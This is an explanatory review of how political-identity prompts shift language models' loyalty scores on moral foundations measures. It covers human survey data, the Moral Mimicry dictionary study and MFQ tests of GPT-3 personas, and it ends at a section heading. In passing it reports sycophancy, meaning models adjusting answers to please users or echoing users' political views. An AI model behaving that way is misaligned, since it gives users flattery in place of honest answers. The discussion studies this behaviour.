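# How political-identity prompts change language models' loyalty scores, and whether models have a default of their own

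## What is a loyalty score, and how do liberals and conservatives differ on it?

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, describes the kinds of concern people draw on when they judge right and wrong. The original version lists five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists measure how much weight a person gives each one with a survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), and in the United States conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty than liberals do. Researchers have since given the MFQ to large language models, often after instructing the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative. They want to know whether the loyalty score changes the way a person's politics would predict, and whether a model has a loyalty score of its own when the prompt assigns no identity. Both questions depend on what the score means in people, and the difference between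 liberals and conservatives is less clear-cut than it is often taken to be.

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out the theory in 2004. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) describes how they compared lists of virtues from many cultures with evolutionary accounts of social behaviour, looking for matches. Care covers sympathy for the vulnerable, and fairness covers reciprocity and rights. Loyalty covers patriotism, self-sacrifice for the group and watchfulness for traitors, which Haidt and Joseph matched with research on how humans form coalitions. Authority covers obedience and the duties of leaders, and purity covers disgust, chastity and the sacred. On this account, everyone is born with an early form of all five, which upbringing then modifies, so adults can differ widely.

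Moral foundations theorists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individual people, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. (Older papers call loyalty "Ingroup".) *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) argues that, as a first approximation, liberals value virtues that rest on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues that rest on all five foundations. If so, liberals would not recognize much of what conservatives say about loyalty as moral talk.

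### From six ratings to one number

Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, presented the MFQ as a remedy for older measures of moral competence, which covered only empathy and justice. The standard version has 30 items, six per foundation, in two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much considerations such as whether someone "showed a lack of loyalty" matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other part, they rate their agreement with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history", which *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* gives as an example of a loyalty item. Ratings run from 0 ("not at all relevant" or "strongly disagree") to 5 ("extremely relevant" or "strongly agree"). The loyalty score is the average of the six loyalty ratings. *Moral foundations theory, political identity,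 and the depiction of morality* scored every foundation this way.

Suppose a respondent rates the three loyalty considerations 4, 3 and 3, and the three loyalty statements 2, 1 and 2. The loyalty score is the average of these six ratings, 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5. A second respondent, who rates everything generously, gets a loyalty score of 3.5. If the first respondent's average over all 30 items is 2.3 and the second's is 4.2, then the first rates loyalty slightly above their other concerns and the second rates it well below theirs, even though the second has the higher loyalty score.

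The two readings differ because of general agreement, a tendency to endorse survey items whatever they contain (psychologists call it acquiescence). Graham and his co-authors found something similar in 2009. Their survey included a decoy item on whether someone believed in astrology, and the 65 of 1,613 respondents who rated it in the upper half of the relevance scale also had higher averages on all five foundations. One remedy is to subtract each respondent's overall average from each of their foundation scores, which is called ipsatizing. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a study in which the political pattern was clearer after ipsatizing than in the raw scores. But an ipsatized score no longer gives the absolute strength of a concern, because a higher loyalty score has to be offset by a lower score on at least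 one other foundation.

A revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality and proportionality (rewards in line with contribution). It keeps loyalty as a separate foundation, with new items and ratings from 1 to 5. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports strong correlations between the two versions among 1,410 people in the United States, India and Canada, so the rankings of people carry over fairly well. Raw scores are not directly comparable, because 2.5 is the midpoint of the old scale but below the midpoint of the new one.

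### How large the human difference is

The 2009 paper is the usual citation for the political difference. In the study closest to the present MFQ, one of four in the paper, 2,212 American volunteers on the Project Implicit website placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative; 1,174 chose a liberal option and 500 a conservative one. The paper only graphs the group averages, but *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) gives the numbers for the same sample. The gap below is the conservative average minus the liberal one.

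| Foundation | Relevance: liberals | Relevance: conservatives | Gap | Statements: liberals | Statements: conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.00 | 3.43 | −0.57 | 3.53 | 2.98 | −0.55 |
| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | −0.67 | 3.76 | 3.05 | −0.71 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | +0.12 | 1.85 | 2.32 | +0.47 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | +0.44 | 2.39 | 3.58 | +1.19 |
| Purity | 2.33 | 3.02 | +0.69 | 1.63 | 3.04 | +1.41 |

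Conservatives scored higher than liberals on loyalty in both parts, as predicted, but the gap was the smallest of the five each time. Averaged across the two parts, it was about 0.3 of a point on a 0-to-5 scale, compared with 0.8 for authority and just over 1 for purity. The spread within each group was close to a full point, so the groups overlap heavily. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random conservative would outscore a random liberal about 65 times in 100 on the loyalty statements and about 54 times in 100 on the relevance ratings.

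Two further details fit poorly with the stark version of the theory. Liberals rated loyalty as more relevant than authority or purity, so they do give it some moral weight. And on the statements, scores below 2.5 indicate disagreement, so conservatives also leaned towards disagreeing with the loyalty items on average, though less than liberals did.

The statements themselves probably explain some of this. The 2009 appendix lists four for loyalty: one on turning in a brother who has committed murder (reverse-scored), one on seeking friends and partners only within one's own ethnic or religious group, one on putting group loyalty above individual concerns, and one on a government favouring its own nation at other nations' expense. A person could easily agree with one and strongly reject another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of items move together (maximum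 1), was only .24 for these four, against .64 for authority and .74 for purity. The current 30-item version has at least one different statement, the one about pride in the country's history, so the 0.47 comes from an early wording and may not hold exactly for the current one.

In the paper's model, which holds age, gender, income and education constant, political identity predicted agreement with the loyalty statements with a standardized coefficient of .67, higher than for authority (.62) or purity (.57). This would look like a contradiction without the low alpha. The model estimates only what the four statements have in common, which is little, and political identity accounts for a good part of it. The coefficient for the relevance ratings of loyalty was .11.

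Politics predicted answers about loyalty much more strongly when the researchers made the question more visceral. In another of the 2009 studies, visitors to the website YourMorals.org said how much money it would take for them to do various unpleasant things, on a scale from "I'd do it for free" to "never for any amount of money". The loyalty items included burning the national flag in private and renouncing one's citizenship. Among the 6,619 people who placed themselves on the liberal–conservative scale, with religious attendance and other factors held constant, politics predicted reluctance more strongly for loyalty (.42) than for authority (.31) or purity (.11). The ranking of the foundations therefore depends on how researchers ask the question. Conservatives and liberals differ modestly in how relevant they say loyalty is, and rather more in what they say they would refuse to do.

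The last of the four studies used a moral foundations dictionary, which is a list of words sorted by foundation, with entries such as "patriot" and "betray" for loyalty. A program counts the share of a text's words that appears under each foundation, as a rough measure of the text's moral emphasis. Graham and his co-authors applied their dictionary to 69 Unitarian sermons, as the liberal sample, and 34 Southern Baptist sermons, as the conservative one. Loyalty words made up 0.52% of the liberal sermons and 0.22% of the conservative ones, the opposite of the expected result. Raters who did not know where the passages came from then read the most influential words in context and scored each use from −1 (rejects the foundation) to 1 (supports it). On this measure the conservative sermons scored higher, .44 to .26. The Unitarians had used words like "group" and "individual" a great deal, often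 in praise of independence. The correction is reasonable, but it also means that for loyalty in particular, a word count alone can rank liberals and conservatives in the wrong order.

### Doubts about the gap

People chose to take part in these online samples, so self-selection may have skewed the results. For comparison, Graham and colleagues (2012) used data from a random telephone sample of 1,001 Americans, but that survey shared only one loyalty item with their questionnaire. Liberals averaged 2.93 on that item and conservatives 3.18, a gap of 0.25. Conservatives again scored higher, though a single item is weak evidence.

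The broadest test is a meta-analysis, *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 89 samples with 33,804 participants and added another 192,870 from YourMorals.org. The basic differences between liberals and conservatives held up. But the effects in the YourMorals data looked inflated compared with the independent samples, partly because that site draws people interested in politics. This somewhat weakens the flag-burning result, which came from the same site. The size of the association also varied by country, political interest, and whether respondents placed themselves on a social or an economic scale.

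Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, reports that in the Kivikangas data the binding foundations were more closely associated with social conservatism than with economic conservatism. His own meta-analysis of 96,851 people outside the United States found effects of about the same size overall, with weaker links in traditional and group-oriented cultures. So there is no single human loyalty gap that a model should reproduce, and a model that matches the YourMorals numbers may well show a larger gap than the general public does.

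The average loyalty score reported for conservatives is probably, to a fair degree, the score of White conservatives. Kivikangas and colleagues found that the link between foundations and politics differs between Black and White respondents. Castilla-Estévez notes that work by Davis and colleagues in 2016 and 2017 found limits to the questionnaire's measurement invariance across race and religion. Measurement invariance means that an item relates to the underlying concern in the same way in every group. Without it, two groups can get different averages even if their concern is the same, which could easily happen with pride in the country's history. The 2009 paper tested for invariance and found no significant problem, but it compared respondents from the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, not racial groups.

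The label "conservative" also covers more than one outlook. Graham and his co-authors noted in 2009 that socialists have often put the group above the individual, while the American right includes libertarians who put the individual first. In their study of what people would do for money, the 1,034 libertarians were more willing than liberals or conservatives to violate each of the five moral foundations.

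People might drift to the right because they already hold binding concerns, or they might join a political side and then pick up its moral concerns. The 2009 paper left this open, because a survey that measures politics and morality once in the same people cannot separate the two explanations. Some psychologists favour an explanation based on group conflict, in which liberals and conservatives look different on loyalty because the items bring to mind groups, such as the nation, that one side already regards as its own. If so, a questionnaire about loyalty to a trade union might shrink the gap or even reverse it. Castilla-Estévez mentions a 2013 study by Frimer and colleagues in which both camps could rely on the same foundations in certain situations. The best reply for the theory's defenders is that nearly every item in the 2009 studies showed the expected pattern, including, presumably,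 most of those that name no particular group. That makes it less likely that the gap is purely an artefact of wording, but it does not settle whether politics or moral concerns come first.

In experiments on language models, the experimenter assigns the political identity, so a change in the loyalty score can be attributed to that assignment. This does not show whether political identity or concern for loyalty comes first in people.

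### Giving a model an identity

The type of model matters. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes a pretrained model as a network that has learned the patterns of language by learning to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Given the opening of a document, it produces a likely continuation. If the document opens with a conservative introducing himself and goes on to a survey, the likely continuation is the answers such a person would plausibly give. If nobody is introduced, the answers could belong to any of the many writers in the training text, so it is unclear whose loyalty score the researcher has measured.

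Most chatbots are pretrained models that developers have trained further as assistants, using sample conversations and ratings of good and bad replies. This training gives them a fairly steady manner of answering, usually polite and cautious on politics. A political instruction has to counteract that manner, or at least add to it. The default score, which the model gives when the prompt assigns no identity, is also easier to attribute to the model itself than a pretrained model's default score is, although how much to read into it is a separate question.

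The simplest way to assign an identity is a label prompt, an instruction such as "You are politically conservative" and nothing more. Only one thing differs between conditions, but the model has to rely on what its training text associates with the word "conservative". The human questionnaire leaves out gun rights, gay rights and similar topics so that respondents won't draw on such associations when rating their own concerns. The closest human counterpart to a model given a label prompt is therefore a participant in the 2012 study, whom the researchers told to answer as "a typical conservative" would, rather than a conservative answering the survey for themselves.

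A biographical persona is a longer prompt describing a fictional person's age, work, religion and circumstances. It could describe, for example, a 58-year-old electrician from rural Ohio who is a deacon at his church and has two sons in the army. It may or may not mention politics. Real people's political views are mixed up with the rest of their lives, so a biographical persona is more realistic than a political label and less likely to produce a caricature. But if the electrician scores high on loyalty, it is hard to tell whether the implied politics or the sons in the army raised the score. Researchers can separate these effects by using many personas and varying the details independently, but this takes far more runs than using a label.

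Telling a model that the user is conservative tests something different from telling the model that it is conservative. "You are a conservative; how relevant is loyalty?" instructs the model to play a part. With "I am a conservative; how relevant is loyalty?", the model is given the user's politics but still answers in its own voice. If the loyalty score rises in the second case, the more likely explanation is that the model is adjusting its answer to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The two prompts could raise the score by the same amount, but only the first instructs the model to answer as a conservative.

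## Does a political label change how much a model writes about loyalty?

Gabriel Simmons, then at the University of California, Davis, seems to have been the first to test whether assigning a model a political identity changes its moral emphasis. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022, revised 2023), he had language models argue moral cases as a liberal and as a conservative, then counted the words that dictionaries link to each moral foundation. He coined the term "moral mimicry" to describe a model reproducing the moral emphases associated with a social group, and found that, overall, the models did this for American liberals and conservatives. But his results for loyalty conflict with one another, and his scoring method could produce a loyalty effect even if the label didn't change how often a model mentions loyalty.

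Later writers don't always use "moral mimicry" as Simmons did. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a model adapting its justifications to the perceived identity of the person prompting it, which is closer to sycophancy. Simmons's prompts instead give the identity to whoever is making the argument. He contrasts his work on this point with that of Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that models used in dialogue tend to repeat users' political views back to them. He calls a text moral if a reader would take it that way, without claiming that the model means anything by it.

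### The prompts and the models

Each prompt combines a scenario, a political identity and a moral stance. It starts with a few sentences describing someone's action. The next words are "As a liberal" or "As a conservative", followed by "here are the moral arguments for why this is a moral thing to do". For the opposite stance, "immoral" replaces the second "moral". The prompt ends with a colon, and the model writes the arguments.

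Suppose someone pulls out of a group project at the last minute. The model argues as a liberal that this was moral, then as a liberal that it was immoral, and does the same as a conservative. Simmons compared liberal and conservative texts only within the same stance, so a difference in vocabulary can't come from the two sides reaching different verdicts. The design is somewhat artificial, because half the time the model is defending a verdict that the person it speaks for might well reject.

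He took 2,000 scenarios from Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives about people following or breaking a norm, and 1,000 from ETHICS, a set of everyday situations that crowd workers wrote. Half of each batch described acceptable behaviour and half unacceptable. From Moral Stories he kept the situation, the character's intention and the action. He dropped the norm and the consequences because they often explain why the action was right or wrong, which could have influenced the model's choice of words. He ran each scenario with every combination of two identities and two stances, which made 12,000 prompts.

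Four models answered every prompt once. Meta's OPT-30B had 30 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and was only pretrained. The other three came from OpenAI and had 175 billion parameters each: text-davinci-001 from the GPT-3 family, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 further on human demonstrations and highly rated samples, and text-davinci-003 on human preferences. Simmons set the models to choose the most likely next word each time and stopped each text after 64 tokens, or about 50 words.

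Every prompt in this experiment included a political identity, so each result compares two labels. If the liberal and conservative texts differ, either label could have caused the difference.

### Turning words into shares

Simmons scored each text with three moral foundations dictionaries. MFDv1, which goes back to the 2009 sermon study, has 324 word stems. MFDv2, which Jeremy Frimer released in 2019, has 2,014 words, each assigned to one category. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists "allegiance" and "follower" among MFDv2's positive loyalty words, and "treason" and "enemy" among the negative ones. The extended dictionary, or eMFD, has 3,270 words. Its makers had people annotate news articles, then gave each word a score between 0 and 1 for every foundation, based on how often the word appeared in connection with that foundation. A single word can therefore add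 a little to all five foundations.

He merged the positive and negative words for each foundation, so "betray" counts towards loyalty as much as "loyal" does. The score therefore measures how much a text discusses loyalty, whether for or against it. Like the Unitarian ministers who praised independence, a liberal persona arguing against blind allegiance would raise its loyalty score each time it used the word "allegiance".

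Each dictionary gives a text five scores, one per foundation, and Simmons converted them into shares:

share of a foundation = its score ÷ the sum of all five scores

If a text contains two care words, one loyalty word and one authority word, loyalty's share is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. Simmons used this share to estimate how likely the model is to express loyalty, given the scenario, the stance and the political identity.

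For a given scenario and stance, the effect of the label is:

effect on a foundation = its share in the liberal text − its share in the conservative text

He averaged these effects over all scenarios and both stances, and also over the three dictionaries when he wanted one figure per foundation. The effects are liberal minus conservative, the reverse of the loyalty gap. The theory predicts positive effects for care and fairness and negative ones for loyalty, authority and purity.

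### The overall result

There are 60 average effects, one for each combination of five foundations, four models and three dictionaries. Of these, 49 were in the predicted direction, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

The 49 matches out of 60 are decent evidence that the labels have a systematic effect, but much weaker evidence than they would be if the 60 comparisons were independent. The three dictionaries share many words and were used to score the same texts. The five shares also have to add up to 100%, so a change in one forces changes in others. If a model used more care words under the liberal label and changed nothing else, care's share would rise and the other four would fall, which is the predicted direction for every foundation except fairness. The same pattern in every model and dictionary would give 48 matches out of 60. The real models did more than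 this, since the liberal label usually raised fairness too, but a high count doesn't require many separate changes.

We also can't infer much about loyalty from the count. Twelve of the 60 effects concern loyalty, and the total could still be 49 even if 11 of those had gone the wrong way. Loyalty is not among the strongest effects Simmons picks out. For OPT and GPT-3, those were purity under the conservative label and fairness under the liberal one. For GPT-3.5, they were authority and care, respectively.

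To compare models of different sizes, he combined the five effects into one number. He named it the MFH-SCORE, after the moral foundations hypothesis, the usual name for the predicted political pattern:

MFH-SCORE = care effect + fairness effect − loyalty effect − authority effect − purity effect

The analysis covered 11 models: five OPT models from 350 million to 30 billion parameters, four GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion, and two GPT-3.5 models. The correlation between size and score was 0.69 for OPT, 0.23 for GPT-3, and 0.84 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 together.

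Simmons concludes that moral mimicry "may relate to model size". This caution is justified because, with only five models, a correlation of at least 0.69 would turn up by chance about one time in five even if size made no difference. The OPT trend also wasn't smooth, since the 13-billion-parameter model showed smaller care and fairness effects than the 6.7-billion one. The jump from 0.23 to 0.84 comes from adding two models that are no larger than the biggest GPT-3 model but had different training, including on computer code. Simmons also notes that parameter count can't be the whole explanation.

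### The results for loyalty

In an appendix, Simmons tried five wordings of the prompt to check that his results didn't depend on one phrase. In some, he asked why the action was "acceptable behavior" or "the right thing to do". Five wordings and three dictionaries give 15 comparisons per foundation.

| Foundation | Predicted under the liberal label | What Simmons found |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Larger share | Larger in all 15 comparisons |
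| Fairness | Larger share | Larger in 13 of 15 |
| Authority | Smaller share | Smaller in all 15 |
| Purity | Smaller share | Smaller for all five wordings with MFDv2; mixed with the other two dictionaries |
| Loyalty | Smaller share | Larger for all five wordings with one dictionary; smaller for three of five with another; smaller or equal for all five with the eMFD |

Loyalty is the only foundation for which the results from one dictionary contradicted the prediction with every wording. The results from the other dictionary were mixed. The appendix attributes both findings to MFDv1, apparently by mistake, and one of them must belong to MFDv2. The complete reversal may be the MFDv2 result, since Simmons discusses MFDv2 first in the preceding passage on purity, but that is a guess. Either way, whether the liberal label raised or lowered loyalty's share depended on the dictionary.

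Two other results in the paper are consistent with this. For the three larger GPT-3 models, Simmons lists care, fairness, purity and authority as moving in the expected direction, but not loyalty. When he compared the Moral Stories scenarios with the ETHICS ones, he reported consistent effects only for care and authority.

The models could write about loyalty when a scenario involved it. In a separate experiment, Simmons gave text-davinci-002 a set of 1,300 short actions, with 260 for each foundation, chosen because the annotators had agreed on which foundation applied. The model used loyalty words more for the loyalty actions than on average across the set, and the same held for the other four foundations. Lack of vocabulary therefore can't explain why the political label had no consistent effect on loyalty. However, on 170 situations that several people had judged in writing, the model's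 mix of foundations was further from the human consensus than an individual person's typically was.

The choice of scenarios might explain part of it. Simmons balanced the 1,300 actions across the foundations, but not the 3,000 scenarios in the main experiment. He acknowledges that the crowd workers behind his datasets leaned left and towards care and fairness. He thinks this doesn't harm the main comparison because the same scenarios are used with both labels. It doesn't bias the comparison, but if few of the scenarios involve a group anyone could be loyal to, the conservative label can do little to bring out talk of loyalty. The average effect would then be close to zero, and a few stray words could change its direction.

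### Why loyalty's share can change by itself

Using shares can also make two texts look different on loyalty when they use the same loyalty words. If a liberal text and a conservative text use the same moral words, except that the conservative one has five more authority words, loyalty makes up a smaller share of the conservative text's moral words. The five-word difference is exaggerated for illustration.

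| Foundation | Words, liberal text | Words, conservative text | Share, liberal text | Share, conservative text | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2 | 2 | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| Fairness | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10% | +10 |
| Loyalty | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10% | +10 |
| Authority | 1 | 6 | 20% | 60% | −40 |
| Purity | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Each text has exactly one loyalty word, but the loyalty effect is +10 points, as though the liberal label had made the model write more about loyalty. If the texts are equally long, dividing the number of loyalty words by the total number of words in each text, as the 2009 study did, would give a loyalty effect of zero.

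Something like this may explain some of the reversed loyalty results, since authority was one of the two foundations that moved most reliably. The opposite error is just as possible. If the liberal label only adds care words, loyalty's share falls in the liberal text, which looks like the predicted effect. So a change in loyalty's share is poor evidence that the model wrote more or less about loyalty. Raw counts, or counts per 100 words, would be better evidence, and easy to compare because Simmons capped all the texts at the same length.

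The MFH-SCORE has the same weakness. In the example it is 20 + 10 − 10 + 40 − 0 = 60, which is exactly twice the combined effect on care and fairness. This always happens when both texts contain dictionary words. Call the combined effect on care and fairness *I*, for the individualizing foundations, and the combined effect on loyalty, authority and purity *B*, for the binding ones. The shares add up to 100% under each label, so whatever one set of foundations gains, the other loses:

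*I* + *B* = 0

MFH-SCORE = *I* − *B* = 2*I*

This holds for every pair of texts, so it also holds for averages over scenarios, stances and dictionaries. The score therefore depends only on how far the label shifts the balance between the two sets, not on how the binding effect is divided among loyalty, authority and purity. A model with effects of −2 points on each of the three scores 12. So does a model with −4 on authority, −4 on purity and +2 on loyalty, although its loyalty effect is in the wrong direction. The correlations with model size are correlations with the care and fairness shift, and they don't show whether larger models are better at reproducing the human difference on loyalty.

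A text with no dictionary words has no shares, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Simmons doesn't explain how he handled these texts. If he left out every pair that included one, the argument above still applies to the remaining pairs. If he counted all five shares as zero, the score becomes 2*I* minus the difference between the labels in the percentage of texts containing any dictionary word. Then a label could change the score just by making the model use moral words less often.

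The paper doesn't show how often this happened. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of group discussions with AI teammates, 71.36% of utterances contained no moral words. Simmons's rate was presumably much lower, because he explicitly prompted for moral arguments. But a list of 324 stems could easily match only one word in a 50-word text. That word's foundation would then get a share of 100%, so a text whose only match was "group" would count entirely as loyalty.

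### How liberals and conservatives actually write

The prediction for loyalty may be wrong for this kind of measure. Conservatives rate loyalty somewhat higher on questionnaires, but they don't necessarily mention it more, and in the 2009 sermons the liberals used more loyalty words. *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?* (Frimer, 2019) repeated the sermon study in two religious settings and extended it to six others in politics, the media and organizations. In its meta-analysis (N = 303,680), conservatives used slightly fewer loyalty words than liberals (r = −.08, 95% CI −.10 to −.05). They used slightly more authority words (.05) and purity words (.14), and the groups did not differ reliably on care or fairness. The effects were on average 38 times smaller than in the original study.

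Simmons cites Frimer's work as a partial replication with smaller effects. That is fair for authority and purity, but for loyalty Frimer found the opposite of the prediction: liberals used more loyalty words. A model that does the same when writing as a liberal therefore fails to mimic liberals if the standard is surveys, but gets the direction right if the standard is real writing. Since pretrained models learn from text, real writing seems at least as reasonable a standard as surveys. By that standard, though, the care and fairness results look odd, because the models showed a steady difference on those foundations and Frimer found almost none in people.

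Counts of loyalty words may also be a poor measure of concern for loyalty. *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes a 2021 study that compared people's language with their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. People more concerned about care, fairness and purity used more of the corresponding words, but there was no such link for loyalty or authority. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* likewise notes that MFDv2's list of positive loyalty words did not correlate significantly with the loyalty foundation. This problem doesn't explain why Simmons's loyalty results were so inconsistent, because the 2021 study found no link for authority either, and authority was among his most consistent foundations.

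### Later tests with written arguments

Simmons suggested supplementing the dictionaries with machine-learning classifiers and human raters. One reason to do so is that word lists often miss moral judgments that depend on context, as Zangari and colleagues note. No published study appears to have repeated Simmons's dictionary experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

The nearest later test is *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The researchers sampled 500 personas that combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Each persona judged 131 relationship disputes from a collection of real anecdotes, chosen because human judges had disagreed about who was in the wrong. The model wrote about 250 words of reasoning and then rated who was more to blame. The researchers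 also scored each position on rating scales for six foundations, the original five plus liberty.

Conservative personas valued loyalty, authority and purity more, and liberal ones valued care and fairness more. This is the pattern Simmons expected, including for loyalty. The method also avoids the problem with shares, because a high rating for authority doesn't force the rating for loyalty down.

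It is still not a clean replication. The personas had ideologies from the Political Compass (libertarian-left, libertarian-right, authoritarian-left and authoritarian-right) instead of the labels "liberal" and "conservative". The word "authoritarian" nearly names authority, which is a binding foundation like loyalty, so it may have increased the emphasis on loyalty too. The prompt also told the model that its reasoning should reflect every aspect of its identity, which is a stronger instruction than Simmons's "As a conservative". Some of the personality descriptions were political as well. They said that personas high in openness had liberal views and that those low in openness tended to be conservative. Liu and colleagues drew the combinations at random, so these descriptions probably blurred the effect of ideology more than they created it. Conscientious personas also emphasized loyalty,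 so politics was not the only trait that mattered.

The two studies differ in their models, labels, scenarios and scoring, so it is impossible to tell which difference explains the clearer loyalty result. A better test would keep Simmons's two labels and paired stances, use current models, let them write at greater length, and replace the word lists. One possible replacement comes from *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick each read one text at a time and marked every foundation as expressed or not expressed. Researchers could then compare the percentage of liberal and conservative texts that express loyalty, and extra authority words would not automatically lower that percentage. However, a model that associates conservatives with loyalty might mark a text as loyal merely because it sounds conservative. Human raters who didn't know which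 label had produced each text could check for this, much as raters did for the 2009 sermons, although they too might recognize a conservative voice.

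## Does a political label change how a model answers questions about loyalty?

A questionnaire avoids the problem with Simmons's shares because the model rates each loyalty item separately, and mentioning loyalty only to reject it doesn't raise the model's score. Two studies have given models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) with liberal and conservative label prompts, and a third scored the arguments that politically labelled personas made. In all three, the labels changed the responses roughly in line with political differences among people. But the conservative personas matched real conservatives poorly, and neither MFQ study reports its personas' loyalty scores as numbers, so much of the evidence on loyalty is indirect.

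### The first test with the MFQ

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 and one version of Google's PaLM, all now several generations old, in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023; published at the EMNLP conference in 2024).

The researchers gave the model each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The prompt listed the six possible ratings and included an example, "The sky is blue," with one of the ratings attached. They varied that rating at random because a model might copy it. They asked each item 50 times, took the most common answer, and averaged these answers for each foundation in the usual way. For the political versions, they added a prompt such as "You are politically liberal."

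Asking each item 50 times is less informative than it sounds. The appendix gives a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next word, so an identical prompt should produce practically the same answer every time. With six example ratings, there are only six different prompts per item. The appendix also describes averaging six responses per item, which doesn't match the 50 repetitions and majority vote in the main text.

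To compare a model with a group of people, Abdulhai and colleagues added up the differences on the five foundations, ignoring their signs:

distance = |care difference| + |fairness difference| + |loyalty difference| + |authority difference| + |purity difference|

The human averages came from 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean students, each divided into liberals, moderates and conservatives. The label results centre on one GPT-3 model, DaVinci2. These are its distances from the anonymous internet users:

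| Label in the prompt | Distance from liberals | Distance from moderates | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.033 | 1.483 | 1.230 |
| Liberal | 2.533 | 1.917 | 2.636 |
| Moderate | 3.367 | 1.483 | 1.770 |
| Conservative | 6.033 | 3.483 | 2.437 |

The liberal label worked more or less as intended, moving DaVinci2 closer to liberals and further from conservatives. The conservative label roughly doubled its distance from conservatives. It also increased the distance from all eight other human groups, including the American and Korean conservatives.

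The conservative label still made the model lean more conservative. Its distance from liberals minus its distance from conservatives gives a rough measure of this lean, with higher numbers being more conservative. The difference is −0.1 with the liberal label, 1.6 with the moderate label, 2.8 with no label and 3.6 with the conservative label, which is the expected order. DaVinci2 seems to have gone past real conservatives in some respects. The paper's chart shows it giving fairness much less weight than they do, and the researchers suggest that it had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

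Without a political label, DaVinci2's answers may look conservative only because they are even. Conservatives give the five foundations similar weight, so a respondent who answers every item alike will resemble them. By the relevance averages that Graham and his co-authors published in 2012, someone who answered 3 to every item would be at a distance of about 1.0 from conservatives and 3.4 from liberals, close to DaVinci2's 1.2 and 4.0. Abdulhai and colleagues note that DaVinci2 did weight the foundations more evenly when it had no label. They also say its training data may have included completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives.

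The distance is a poor measure of loyalty in particular. In the 2012 figures, averaged over both parts of the questionnaire, the gaps between liberals and conservatives on the five foundations add up to about 3.4 points, and loyalty contributes only 0.3 of that. A persona that matched conservatives on the other four foundations and liberals on loyalty would be 0.3 points from conservatives, closer than DaVinci2 ever got.

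The comparison with the anonymous users is also flawed because their averages come from the first study in the 2009 paper, which asked only for relevance ratings, while the models also rated the statements. People score lower on the loyalty statements than on the relevance items, so even a model that imitated these liberals or conservatives perfectly would show some distance from their averages on loyalty.

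The evidence for the label effect also comes from a single model, DaVinci2. According to the paper's appendix, the other three GPT-3 models and PaLM did not adapt to the labels in the same way. The researchers had picked DaVinci2 for the later experiments partly because its scores were the most human-like.

### How steady the loyalty answers were

The paper's only loyalty figures are standard deviations for individual items, which measure how much the repeated answers varied. They cover the first ten considerations in the relevance part, two of which concern loyalty.

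| Loyalty consideration | DaVinci2 | DaVinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone's action showed love for their country | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| Whether someone did something to betray their group | 0.60 | 0.00 |

DaVinci3 gave the same rating for betrayal every time, but its rating for love of country varied more than its rating for any of the other nine considerations. If the temperature was 0, only the rating attached to "The sky is blue" changed between askings, so this irrelevant example shifted the love of country rating by more than a point in a typical asking, several times the human loyalty gap.

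A score built from six items is steadier than the answer to any one of them because some of the variation cancels out, and taking the most common answer removes more of it. Abdulhai and colleagues tested how stable these scores were by placing a dialogue before the questionnaire, chosen from 50 that were randomly selected from a collection of books and not meant to bear on morality. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores varied little across dialogues, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier overall.

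The researchers see this as a sign of a persistent moral bias that could carry over into the model's other uses. The result shows that the loyalty score doesn't shift with whatever text comes first, but not that it would stay the same under an instruction, because a snippet of dialogue doesn't assign the model an identity.

They also looked for prompts that would raise each foundation relative to the others. For loyalty, "You would sacrifice yourself for your country" worked best, ahead of candidates including "You are a loyal person" and "You are a team player". So DaVinci2's loyalty score could move when a prompt described loyalty directly. A political label has a harder job, because the model must first connect conservatism with loyalty. (The researchers used these prompts and the political labels in a charity-donation task as well.)

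### Twelve open-weight models

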